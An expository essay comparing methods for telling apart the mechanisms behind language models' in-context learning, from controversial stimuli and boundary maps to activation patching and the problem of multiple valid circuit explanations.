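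If the pool contains too few such inputs, it may be possible to generate them, as Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte (2019) did for image-recognition networks in *Controversial stimuli*. They wanted to identify networks that rely on features people ignore but still do well on ordinary photographs. For example, a network might distinguish pets from wild animals by traces the camera leaves in the image, because owners photograph pets with phones and professionals photograph wild animals with better equipment.

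A controversial stimulus is an image that two networks confidently put in different classes, a and b. Golan and colleagues scored each image by

min{P₁(a), 1 − P₁(b), P₂(b), 1 − P₂(a)},

where P₁(a) is the probability that the first network gives to class a. The score is high only if the first network accepts a and rejects b while the second does the opposite. They started from random noise and adjusted the pixels step by step to raise the score, aiming for at least 0.75. The point at 8.5 on the line would score only 0.65, because logistic regression gives B a probability of 0.65 there. More ordinary examples of both classes would make it more confident.

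Thirty people then rated how likely each of 720 controversial images and 100 ordinary ones was to contain each digit. A generative network predicted these ratings best of the nine networks tested. It models what each digit looks like and picks the digit that best explains the image. No network predicted a person's ratings as well as other people's ratings did.

On the ordinary images alone, however, networks trained only to tell the digits apart predicted the ratings better than the generative network did. Results from inputs chosen to separate mechanisms may therefore not hold for ordinary inputs. For example, a language model might recognise the topic of a normal news story but copy the labels of neighbouring stories when a story is strange.

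Golan, Siegelman and colleagues (2022), in *Testing the limits of natural language models for predicting human language judgments*, applied the method to nine language models. They asked 100 people which of two sentences they would be more likely to come across. With random pairs of sentences from Reddit, the models did not differ significantly in how well they predicted people's choices. With pairs on which two models strongly disagreed, many differences were significant. In one such pair, GPT-2 gave the higher rating to a question about where someone called Vernon Roche was, and ELECTRA to a statement about what causes rust. All ten people who saw the pair chose the statement about rust. Replacing words to make the models disagree more widened these differences, and the weakest models did worse than chance.

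Later work has mostly used the idea to rank models with fewer human judgements. *Sample-Efficient Human Evaluation of Large Language Models via Maximum Discrepancy Competition* (2024) selects the instructions that best separate two language models and has people choose the better reply. *Evaluating Reward Model Generalization via Pairwise Maximum Discrepancy Competitions* (2026) does much the same for reward models, which score other models' replies. *Model-diff* (2024) samples a vast space of possible texts and counts how often two models' predictions differ by a given amount, which helps show whether a disagreement is common or rare.

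A researcher can also design discriminating inputs by hand. *Distinguishing rule- and exemplar-based generalization in learning systems* (2021) uses a test called partial exposure. For example, a learner sees a red circle and a red square, both labelled "dax", and a blue square labelled "fep", then has to label a blue circle. Colour alone explains all three labels, so a learner that looks for the simplest rule answers "fep". A learner that compares whole objects rates both labels equally, because the blue circle has the same shape as one "dax" and the same colour as the "fep". Logistic regression on these two features also answers "fep", so the test separates it from a learner that compares whole objects.

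*Transformers generalize differently from information stored in context vs weights* (Chan, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2022) applied this test to language models, with nonsense words as labels. A model with 70 billion parameters followed the simple rule more often than similarity alone would predict, while one with 1 billion behaved almost exactly as similarity would predict. Small transformers trained for the study relied on similarity for examples in the prompt, unless their training had required rules. The transformer design therefore doesn't determine which of the two mechanisms a model uses. Size may not determine it either, since the much newer Claude Opus 4.6 still behaved like a distance-based rule on two-column tables.

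Discriminating inputs are less useful if the language model's two most likely answers to them are nearly tied, because even a tiny change to the model can then alter its answer. In *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) used such "border inputs" to detect when a company has quietly changed the model behind its service. They sent each candidate input three times at the lowest temperature and kept those that got different answers. They tested the method on 131 services, and it costs about a thirtieth as much as earlier methods that use only the model's answers, because border inputs are so sensitive to changes.

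This sensitivity is a problem for a study of mechanism because two copies of one model that differ only in how they round numbers could disagree on many inputs near the decision boundary. A model may also agree with itself much less on the chosen inputs than on the full test set, so researchers should measure self-agreement on the chosen inputs.

### Mapping the boundary

A researcher can get each model's label for every point on a grid instead of looking for disagreements. On the line of twelve examples, 3-NN's label changes at 4.5, 7.75 and 9.25, while logistic regression's changes only once. This method would reveal the island even if the researcher had no reason to look for it.

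In 2024, Zhao and colleagues used grids of 50 by 50 points and found scattered patches of the wrong label. Accuracy tended to rise with more examples, but one model's predictions were still patchy with 256. Swapping the meaningless label names "Foo" and "Bar" also changed the predictions, which would not happen with kNN or logistic regression.

*Scalable In-Context Learning on Tabular Data via Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models* (2025) later mapped the decision boundary of a language model adapted to tables. The paper describes the boundary as uneven and somewhat like a nearest-neighbour boundary, but concludes that the model does far more than average its neighbours. This is a judgement by eye. A count of matching grid points, like the one Garnelo and Czarnecki made for two-column tables, would be easier to check.

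Maps are best at separating a rule with one straight boundary from a rule that depends on nearby examples. They become impractical with more columns. At 50 positions per column, two columns need 2,500 queries and four need 6.25 million. A patchy map can also come from random variation, so the researcher should draw it at least twice.

### Changing the demonstrations

Another approach is to keep the new input fixed and change the examples. Four such changes affect the two rules on the line as follows.

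| Change to the examples | New input | 3-NN | Logistic regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the A's at 8.4 and 8.5 | 8 | A becomes B | Stays B |
| Change the label at 8.4 to B | 8 | A becomes B | Stays B |
| Duplicate the B at 8 | 8 | A becomes B | Stays B |
| Move the A at 8.6 to 100 | 2 | Stays A | A becomes B |

3-NN uses only the three closest examples, so small changes near the new input can reverse its answer and distant changes have no effect. Logistic regression fits all the examples at once, so distant changes can affect its answer. If the A at 8.6 moves to 100, the best fit labels everything below about 13 as B, including the A's at 1, 2 and 3. A researcher can make the same changes in a language model's prompt to see which rule its answers follow.

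Flipping every label in the demonstrations shows whether a predictor learns from them or relies on prior knowledge. With two labels, kNN and logistic regression would reverse every answer, apart from ties, while a model that ignored the demonstrations would reverse none.

Krishna Kumar (2025), in *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning*, ran this test on eight models with 1 to 12 billion parameters. With eight correctly labelled film reviews from SST-2 in the prompt, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct classified 92.5% of new reviews correctly. Flipping the labels in the prompt reduced its accuracy to 47.4%, but accuracy should have fallen to 7.5% if the model had learned only from the demonstrations. These accuracies imply that the model reversed its answer on roughly 45% to 60% of the reviews, which rules out both pure kNN and pure prior knowledge.

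The model might have followed the demonstrations on some reviews and its prior knowledge on others. The AG News results make this less likely as a general explanation. With switched labels, 44% of Llama's answers were correct, 21% followed the switched labels, and 35% were wrong in some other way. With correct demonstrations, it was wrong on only 14% of stories, so the conflict seems to have caused many new errors.

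The outcome also depends on the task. *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025) found that all the models it tested could learn flipped labels on tasks about understanding information in the prompt. The models included Mamba2 and Zamba2, which have only about 1.3 and 1.2 billion parameters and don't rely entirely on attention. A failure to follow flipped labels on film reviews may therefore come from how strongly the model associates certain words with "positive" and "negative".

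Duplicating demonstrations can separate ordinary logistic regression from kernel regression, which averages all the labels by similarity, only if the researcher duplicates some and not others. *From Compression to Expression* (2025) reports that adding new demonstrations raised accuracy, while repeating old ones left it largely unchanged. But repeating the whole set equally often would not change the predictions of either method. It would affect a kNN rule with a fixed number of neighbours, because copies would count as some of those neighbours.

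In each of 11 tables, Garnelo and Czarnecki shifted all the rows of one class together in five steps, from the greatest overlap with the other rows to complete separation. They scored each predictor from 0, for always giving the most common label, to 1, for matching the best standard classifier on the original table. Logistic regression's score rose by an average of 0.368 per step, but Claude Opus 4.6's rose by only 0.089. Even with complete separation, Claude scored only about 0.4, while all the standard classifiers succeeded. This is evidence against both kNN and logistic regression as Claude's mechanism on wide tables, since both can easily classify well-separated classes.

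### Comparing probabilities

Labels don't show how close a decision was, so probabilities can separate rules that give the same label everywhere in a region. At 10 on the line, 3-NN and logistic regression both predict B, 3-NN by a unanimous vote of its three neighbours and logistic regression with a probability of 0.78. At 20, the vote is still unanimous, but logistic regression's probability has risen to 0.997. A typical Gaussian process's probability would move back towards 0.5 so far from any example.

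When a company doesn't provide its model's probabilities, a researcher can estimate them by asking the same question many times at a normal temperature and counting how often each answer appears.

Researchers can also use a model's probabilities to test whether its in-context learning is Bayesian, meaning that it updates its beliefs by the rules of probability. Suppose a model gives an outcome a probability of 70%. The researcher draws a result at that rate, adds it to the prompt as if it were real, and asks for the probability of the same outcome next time. Over many repetitions, a Bayesian learner's new forecasts should average 70% if the order of the data doesn't matter. *AutoElicit* (2024) reviews earlier evidence that language models violate this condition. This evidence counts against Bayesian updating but doesn't favour kNN over logistic regression.

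Numeric predictions can be even more informative. kNN averages its neighbours' outputs, so it cannot predict a value above the highest output in the examples. Linear regression extends the trend, so any input well outside the range of the examples separates the two.

In *From Words to Numbers*, Vacareanu, Negru and colleagues (2024) asked whether language models were just a better kind of kNN. They gave 50 examples to each language model and to 70 versions of kNN, which varied in the number of neighbours, their weighting and the distance measure. Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3 Sonnet were more accurate than all 70 on every dataset. On one linear task, Claude 3 Opus had an average error of 0.14, compared with 0.12 for linear regression and 5.32 for a random forest, which, like kNN, averages the outputs of similar examples.

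This is good evidence that Claude 3 Opus wasn't using any of those versions of kNN, but weaker evidence about what it did instead, because Vacareanu and colleagues compared errors rather than individual predictions. A kNN rule with a better similarity measure could also have done well.

### Testing under a shift in the inputs

Rules that agree on inputs similar to the examples may disagree on unfamiliar ones. In *Is In-Context Learning Learning?*, de Wynter (2025) tested four language models on nine artificial tasks, such as PARITY (deciding whether a string of ones and zeros has an even number of zeros). Random generators produced the examples and test inputs, and de Wynter changed the generators' probabilities to make five test sets for each task, at distances of 0 to 0.85 from the examples.

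Accuracy fell as the distance grew, with an average slope of −0.6. The slope was steepest, at −1.4, with chain-of-thought prompting, in which the model writes out its reasoning before answering. If these slopes are in percentage points per step between the five test sets, accuracy fell in total by about 2 points on average and about 6 with chain of thought.

But de Wynter's standard classifiers, which included kNN, decision trees and a small neural network, also became less accurate on every task where they were tested except PARITY. A fall in accuracy therefore does little to distinguish a language model from kNN. Comparing individual answers before and after the shift would be more useful. If a language model works like kNN, the two should keep agreeing as their accuracy falls, and make the same new mistakes. de Wynter doesn't report this agreement.

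The same experiments give clearer evidence about where the models got their information. When de Wynter replaced the instructions with random words, accuracy was low with few examples but close to normal with many. The models must have learned these tasks mostly from the examples, unlike Llama on film reviews. Shuffling the examples also had little effect on average accuracy, as we would expect from kNN or logistic regression, though it may have changed individual answers.

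### A protocol

These methods work best together, and the order of the steps matters:

1. Write each rival mechanism as a program, and fix its features, similarity measure and settings in advance. Include the language model without demonstrations as a further rival, to represent prior knowledge.
2. Run the rivals on a large pool of inputs and compute kappa between each pair. If two of them never disagree, find or generate new inputs.
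3. Choose inputs on which the rivals confidently disagree, without looking at the answers of the model under test. Vary which rival gives which label, and keep a random sample of ordinary inputs for comparison.
4. Ask the model about each chosen input at least twice to measure its self-agreement, which limits its kappa with any rule.
5. Compute the model's kappa with each rival from the same inputs and answers, and use a paired bootstrap to get a confidence interval for the difference.

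In the third step, selecting inputs on which the model disagreed with kNN would produce a low kappa whatever mechanism the model used.

With two rivals and two labels, the model must match exactly one rival on each chosen input. Suppose it matches kNN on 120 of 200 inputs and logistic regression on the other 80. The 95% confidence interval for kNN's share is about 53% to 67%, so the model is closer to kNN on these inputs. If its self-agreement is near 1, the result also shows that it follows neither rule consistently. With more than two labels, the model may match neither rival, and the researcher should report how often this happens.

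Narnoli and Surdeanu could apply much of this to answers they already have. They could then change the demonstrations and check whether the model's answers change as they would under the leading rival mechanism.

The protocol can rule out the rivals that the researcher has named, but it can't prove that the last one left is the model's mechanism. On the line, a program could answer A below 4.5 and between 7.75 and 9.25, and B everywhere else. It would match 3-NN on every input, apart from ties at the cuts, so no choice of input would tell the two apart. Changing the examples would distinguish this program from 3-NN, because the program's answers would stay the same.

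A better program could recalculate the cuts whenever the examples change, store them, and check where each new point falls. It would match 3-NN after every change to the examples without searching for a new point's neighbours. This is a reasonable way to classify points, and no comparison of labels could distinguish it from a search for neighbours. For any finite set of tests, someone could also write a program that stores the observed answers and does something different on all other inputs, but that is an implausible mechanism for a language model.

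## What can a model's internals show that its answers cannot?

Two programs can classify points identically even though one searches for neighbouring points and the other looks up stored boundaries, and anyone who reads their code will see the difference. Nobody can read a neural network this way, but researchers with its weights can record what each part computes on a prompt, change one part, and see what happens to the answer. In-context learning is a good test of how much such experiments add, because Narnoli and Surdeanu used kappa to compare two accounts of it, gradient descent and a nearest-neighbour vote.

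### Gradient descent without changing the weights

The gradient-descent account began with small regression problems, in which a transformer reads pairs of inputs and outputs and predicts the output for a new input. Akyürek and colleagues proved in 2022 that a transformer can carry out gradient descent on a linear model and can also compute ridge regression, which finds the best weights in one calculation while penalising large ones. Von Oswald and colleagues (2023) related a layer of attention to one step of gradient descent.

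The link takes only a few lines of algebra. Suppose a linear model predicts w·x for an input x, and all its weights w start at zero. One step of gradient descent on the squared error, with step size η, changes the weights to η Σ yᵢxᵢ, where xᵢ and yᵢ are the input and output of each demonstration. The prediction for a new input x is then

ŷ = η Σ yᵢ (xᵢ · x).

The product xᵢ · x is large when the two inputs point in the same direction, so each demonstration's output counts in proportion to its input's similarity to the new input. A single step of gradient descent is therefore a similarity-weighted vote. A transformer that performed only this step would fit both accounts that Narnoli and Surdeanu compare.

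The accounts differ from the second step on, because gradient descent then adds up the remaining errors instead of the outputs. With two demonstrations, 1 → 1 and 2 → 2, and a step size of 0.1, the prediction for an input of 3 is 1.5 after one step, 2.25 after two and 2.63 after three. It approaches 3, whereas a weighted average of the two outputs could never exceed 2.

These proofs show that some set of weights would make a transformer learn in this way, but not that training on ordinary text produces such weights. Narnoli and Surdeanu review several attempts to test whether it does. Dai and colleagues (2023) compared in-context learning in language models with fine-tuning, where gradient descent changes the weights, and interpreted in-context learning as a hidden form of fine-tuning. Deutch and colleagues (2024) re-examined that comparison and found only a weak correlation, along with problems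 in the measures and baselines. Untrained networks, which cannot learn from demonstrations, got similarity scores about as high as trained ones.

Deutch and colleagues also pointed out that information flows differently when a model is fine-tuned than when it reads a prompt. In fine-tuning, the correction to an early layer depends on how later layers used its output. When the model reads a prompt, its early layers finish processing each word before later layers start on it.

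Shen and colleagues (2024) compared the two processes in models trained on natural text and found that the processes behaved differently from each other. For example, the order of the demonstrations affected them differently. The hand-built weights in the proofs also had properties that real models' weights don't.

Fu and colleagues (2024) proposed a different algorithm for the regression problems. They found that a transformer's predictions improve from layer to layer much faster than gradient descent allows, at a rate closer to that of Newton's method, which also uses the curvature of the error. If gradient descent halves the error at each step, the first four steps leave 0.5, 0.25, 0.125 and 0.063 of it. Newton's method roughly squares the remaining fraction at each step, which gives 0.5, 0.25, 0.063 and 0.004. Both methods end at the same solution, so comparing final answers might not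 distinguish them, but comparing predictions at the intermediate layers can.

Zhou and colleagues (2025) reported evidence for some kind of error correction. In their tests, rare examples influenced language models more than common ones, as expected if an example counts more when the model predicted it badly. A plain vote would not produce this effect. The critics' results therefore count against the claim that in-context learning is implicit fine-tuning, but they don't rule out every process that learns from errors.

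### Attention as a weighted vote

Narnoli and Surdeanu offer the likeness between attention and weighted kNN as an intuition, but there is an exact version of it. At each position in the prompt, an attention head computes a query q for the current position, and a key kᵢ and a value vᵢ for each earlier one. All three are lists of numbers. The head compares the query with every key and returns a weighted average of the values. Here is that average next to a vote in which closer examples count more:

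| Vote with Gaussian weights | Attention |
|---|---|
| Σ yᵢ exp(−‖x − xᵢ‖² / 2h²) / Σ exp(−‖x − xᵢ‖² / 2h²) | Σ vᵢ exp(q · kᵢ / √d) / Σ exp(q · kᵢ / √d) |

In the vote, ‖x − xᵢ‖ is the distance between the new input and an example, and h sets how quickly an example's influence fades with distance. In attention, d is the number of entries in a key.

Santos, Gonçalves and colleagues (2026) show in *Sparse Attention as Compact Kernel Regression* that standard attention and Gaussian kernel regression are identical if every query and key has length 1 and h² = √d. The squared distance between q and kᵢ is then 2 − 2q · kᵢ, so the two exponentials differ only by a constant factor, which cancels when we divide. Plain kNN is the variant of kernel regression that gives the k nearest keys equal weight and the rest none, whereas standard attention gives every position some weight.

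Real queries and keys don't all have length 1. If they did, with d = 128, a key pointing directly away from the query would still get 84% of the weight of a key identical to the query. A head can pick out a few demonstrations only if its queries or keys are much longer than 1. But when keys differ in length, a longer key gets more weight than a shorter one at the same distance, so attention no longer depends on distance alone.

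Attention's measure of similarity is also learned. *Supervised Learning with In-Context Prediction* (2025) contrasts ordinary kernel regression, which uses only the distance between inputs, with an attention method that learns from the outputs which differences matter. In a language model, training determines the queries, keys and values, so a value may not be a label, and two texts about the same subject may not count as close. A later layer can reverse what an earlier head contributed, and the model can use knowledge stored in its weights, while kNN has no such knowledge.

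*Understanding In-Context Learning on Structured Manifolds* (2025) constructs a transformer that performs kernel regression exactly. Transformers can also implement gradient descent, so researchers have to look inside trained models to find out which method, if either, they use.

### Tracing a label through the network

Gao and Gao found that three small models look up labels by the class of each demonstration, and they traced this lookup step by step. Their prompts contained up to twelve short sentences with invented labels, such as "foo" after a pleasant remark and "bar" after a complaint. A model could not have learned these labels in training, so it had to get them from the prompt.

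Most of their experiments used activation patching. They ran the model on two prompts that differed only in one sentence or label, copied part of its internal activity from one run into the other, and measured how much of the difference between the two answers this reproduced. They measured the answer by the margin, the log-probability of the right label minus that of the wrong one. A margin of 2 means that the model assigns the right label about seven times the probability of the wrong one.

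In Qwen3-4B, the lookup has three main steps:

1. In the middle layers, about twenty heads copy the class of each sentence to the position of the label that follows it.
2. At the end of the prompt, the model works out the class of the new sentence. Two heads account for about 40% of the effect that this class has on the answer.
3. In the upper layers, about ninety "reader" heads attend to the labels whose stored class matches the new sentence, and copy those labels towards the output.

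The patching results show that the model finds a label by its stored class and then copies the label, as in a lookup table. When Gao and Gao replaced one sentence with a sentence of the other class, the margin fell by 2.87, and the keys at the label positions accounted for 2.35 of this. When they swapped the two labels throughout the prompt, the margin changed by 7.18, and 86% of that effect came through the values.

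Switching off 20 of the readers lowered the margin by 0.74, while switching off 20 random heads from the same layers had almost no effect. Most of these results are changes in margin, but one experiment also measured accuracy. The models scored 50% on some rules they could not learn from demonstrations, such as rules about the third letter of a word. When Gao and Gao wrote the class into the label positions, accuracy rose to 71%. The class had been missing, and the later steps evidently worked once it was supplied.

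This supports the broad claim that a demonstration's label counts more when the demonstration better matches the new input, but the matching is much coarser than in kNN. Suppose the prompt contains five complaints about food and one about a waiter, and the new sentence complains about a waiter. A kNN rule based on text similarity would give the prompt's waiter complaint more weight than the food complaints, while a lookup by class would weight all six equally.

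The circuit also has features that no kNN rule needs. Until some label has appeared twice, the readers mostly attend to the start of the prompt and copy nothing useful. Accuracy was about 20% with one demonstration per class and 96% with six, whereas a nearest-neighbour rule can work with one. Another two dozen heads work against the most recent label, offsetting the readers' tendency to favour it. Gao and Gao found no step that resembles a gradient update. One step of gradient descent is itself a weighted vote, so the absence of a second step that corrects a first guess is more informative.

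When labels are ordinary words, their meanings also influence the model's answers. Gao and Gao gave the model the same prompts with meaningful labels, such as "animal" and "food", and then with those labels swapped. In Qwen3-4B the margin was 5.40 with the natural labels and 0.35 with the swapped ones. Half the sum, 2.87, is the part that follows the demonstrations, and half the difference, 2.52, is the part that follows the meaning of the words. The second part mostly bypasses the lookup. If GPT-4o-mini works in a similar way, which outsiders cannot check without its weights, its answers on news stories labelled "Sports" or "Business" combine a lookup with prior knowledge, and its kappa with kNN reflects both.

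Other recent studies also find retrieval, but not always of labels. In *Mechanism of Task-oriented Information Removal in In-context Learning* (2025), switching off one attention head in layer 6 caused a very large drop in accuracy. This head attends to earlier copies of the current token, here the colon before each label, and collects the model's internal state at those positions. Because it matches punctuation rather than similar texts, it gives little support to a nearest-neighbour interpretation.

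*Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning* (2025) distinguishes attention heads that recognise the task, including its possible labels, from heads that learn which texts go with which label. Switching off either group mainly impaired that group's function. When the demonstrations had scrambled or reversed labels, switching off the task-learning heads left accuracy unchanged or raised it. Those heads had apparently been passing on the demonstrations' labels, right or wrong, as a vote over those labels would.

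Models can also benefit from demonstrations without copying. *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* (2025) examines models whose training discouraged them from copying earlier text. Their accuracy still improved on most tasks when the number of demonstrations rose from one to five. The study is mainly about tasks whose answers don't appear in the prompt. In classification the answers usually do appear there, so the study doesn't contradict the view that models classify by copying.

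### Two networks that add perfectly

Small networks trained on modular addition can give the same answers using apparently different circuits. In modular addition, sums wrap around as hours do on a clock, so 10 + 3 = 1 on a 12-hour dial. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers to add numbers from 0 to 58 this way. Two of their networks got every sum right, so the label kappa between them is 1.

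Both networks place the numbers around a circle. According to Zhong and colleagues, one uses a "Clock" algorithm, which adds the angles of the two numbers. This requires multiplication, which attention can supply. The other has fixed attention and uses a "Pizza" algorithm, which takes the midpoint between the two numbers and finds which line through the centre it lies on. On a 12-hour dial, the midpoints of 1 and 3, of 12 and 4, and of 7 and 9 all lie on the line through 2 and 8, and each pair adds up to 4.

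The Pizza method fails when the two numbers are opposite each other on the dial. The midpoint of 1 and 7 is the centre, and so is the midpoint of 2 and 8, but the sums are 8 and 10. The network handles this by using several circles with the numbers in different orders, so that a pair opposite each other on one circle is closer together on another.

For inputs a and b, each algorithm gives every possible answer c a score:

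Clock: cos(w(a + b − c))

Pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

Here w depends on the spacing of the numbers around the circle. The extra factor in the Pizza formula is the same for every c, so it doesn't change which answer scores highest unless it is zero. But it makes the network less confident when a and b are far apart on the circle, which kappa cannot detect because it doesn't measure confidence.

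Zhong and colleagues could detect it in several ways:

| Measurement | Clock network | Pizza network |
|---|---|---|
| Independence of the correct answer's score from a − b (0 to 1) | 0.85 | 0.17 |
| Similarity of the score's response to small changes in a and in b | 0.33 | 0.99 |
| Accuracy with only the first three circles | 100% | 91.4% |

The first row needs only the networks' output scores, while the others require access to the network's internal representations of the numbers. When Zhong and colleagues kept one circle at a time in the Pizza network, the Pizza formula also explained about 99% of the variation in scores, compared with 75% for the Clock formula.

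But later researchers have disputed that these are two algorithms. Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, downloaded the original networks and studied the neurons that use the same circle as a group. In both networks, more than 99% of the variation in these neurons' inputs lay in a flat disc, the shape that the Pizza account predicts. They concluded that both networks use the same algorithm and that the Clock does not occur naturally. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) also describes both as versions of one algorithm, an approximate form of the Chinese Remainder Theorem, "despite their low level differences".

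The measurements are compatible. Zhong and colleagues looked mainly at output scores and how those scores respond to changes, while Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues looked at an early layer, and two networks can share an early representation but use it differently. The dispute is largely about how much two procedures can differ and still count as one algorithm, the question Buller and Flanagan disagreed about. Internal measurements can establish the differences, but researchers have to decide which ones matter.

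### Can several internal explanations be right?

Internal evidence does not always settle what a single network does. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, using networks small enough to search exhaustively. One network computed XOR, which returns 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. One algorithm for XOR checks that at least one input is 1 and that they are not both 1. Another checks for "only the first" and "only the second", and returns 1 if either holds.

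The network had two hidden layers of three neurons each. Méloux and colleagues found 85 circuits, or parts of the network, that computed XOR perfectly by themselves. On average, each circuit had 535.8 consistent interpretations as a set of logic gates, for a total of about 45,500. The researchers also started from two candidate algorithms and looked for places in the network that behaved like the algorithms' intermediate steps, even when the researchers changed the activity there. Both algorithms passed this test perfectly, with 159 different mappings to the network in total.

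Larger networks had more explanations, though training on several tasks at once reduced the number. These are toy networks, and each part of a language model has to do far more. But Méloux and colleagues are right that anyone who thinks the problem disappears in larger models needs to explain why.

In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) found a related problem in five language models with up to 1.4 billion parameters. They ran an automated search 75 times for the circuit that continues a sequence that appeared earlier in the prompt, using common words in some runs and rare words in others. The circuits looked different, but connections found only with rare words also helped with common ones, and vice versa. In all but the smallest model, a shared core achieved at least 99% of the circuits' performance.

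Makou and colleagues also trained small transformers to copy from the prompt after one cue and answer from memory after another, to check that their tests could detect a real difference. The tests correctly found two mechanisms. Different circuit diagrams are therefore weak evidence of different mechanisms unless the circuits also behave differently when researchers swap the inputs.

Mahale (2026) reached a more pessimistic conclusion in *Explanation Multiplicity* after searching GPT-2 small, an old and simple language model, for the circuit that identifies the recipient in a sentence about giving. Mahale varied seven choices that a competent analyst could defend, such as how to switch off a component and how to score the result. Among the combinations of choices that produced a circuit, 48% placed the behaviour mainly in early layers and 44% mainly in late ones. The median overlap between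 two circuits was 4% of their connections.

Mahale also computed error consistency between the circuits, which was only 0.015, and takes this as evidence that they are not one mechanism described in different ways. But a low kappa can have other causes here, as it can between any two predictors. The circuits ranged from 10 to 10,000 connections, and average accuracy at some sizes was only 51%. Many of the circuits probably failed to reproduce the model's behaviour, and two failed copies can make unrelated errors even if they come from the same mechanism. Larger circuits were more accurate and still had a kappa below 0.05, but removing most of a network may itself cause errors that the full model wouldn't make. The result does show that the circuits are not interchangeable, so an analyst who reports only one of them leaves out a lot of uncertainty.

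Some of that uncertainty may be reducible. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) distinguishes two problems. An explanation can change because the analyst used too few inputs or a noisy method, or there can be several explanations that no amount of data could decide between. Unstable results are consistent with the second problem but don't prove it. When Mahale compared only circuits of the same size, the chance that two analyses would disagree about the layers fell from 57% to 27%.

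*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from a brain-scanning study in which a standard analysis made a dead salmon appear to respond to photographs. The paper recommends running the same analysis on a network with random weights, which has learned nothing. In the gradient-descent comparison, for example, this kind of check showed that untrained networks matched trained ones. The paper also explains why intervening on a network may not single out one explanation. If several pathways can each produce the answer, an experiment can find any of them, and switching one off may not change the answer.

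Some of these objections apply to Gao and Gao's circuit. To test whether their named heads were enough, they replaced every other head's output at the end of the prompt with an average. When they took the average over ordinary text, the named heads did no better than random ones. When they used outputs from similar prompts instead, 79 heads preserved about half of the margin for one kind of label and 59% for another, and random heads did much worse. They give good reasons for preferring similar prompts, but another analyst could have stopped at the first result.

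Their main finding is more secure because it doesn't depend on a particular list of heads. Changing a demonstration's class changed the answer a lot, while replacing a sentence with another of the same class and length changed the margin by only 0.08. The same distinction between stored class and copied label appeared in all three models, even though the heads involved differed.

Gao and Gao could test the nearest-neighbour reading directly with a small extension. They could replace a demonstration with one of the same class that is much closer to the new sentence, using a similarity measure chosen in advance. Weighted kNN predicts that the readers will give its label more attention and that the margin will change accordingly, whereas a lookup by class predicts almost no change in either.
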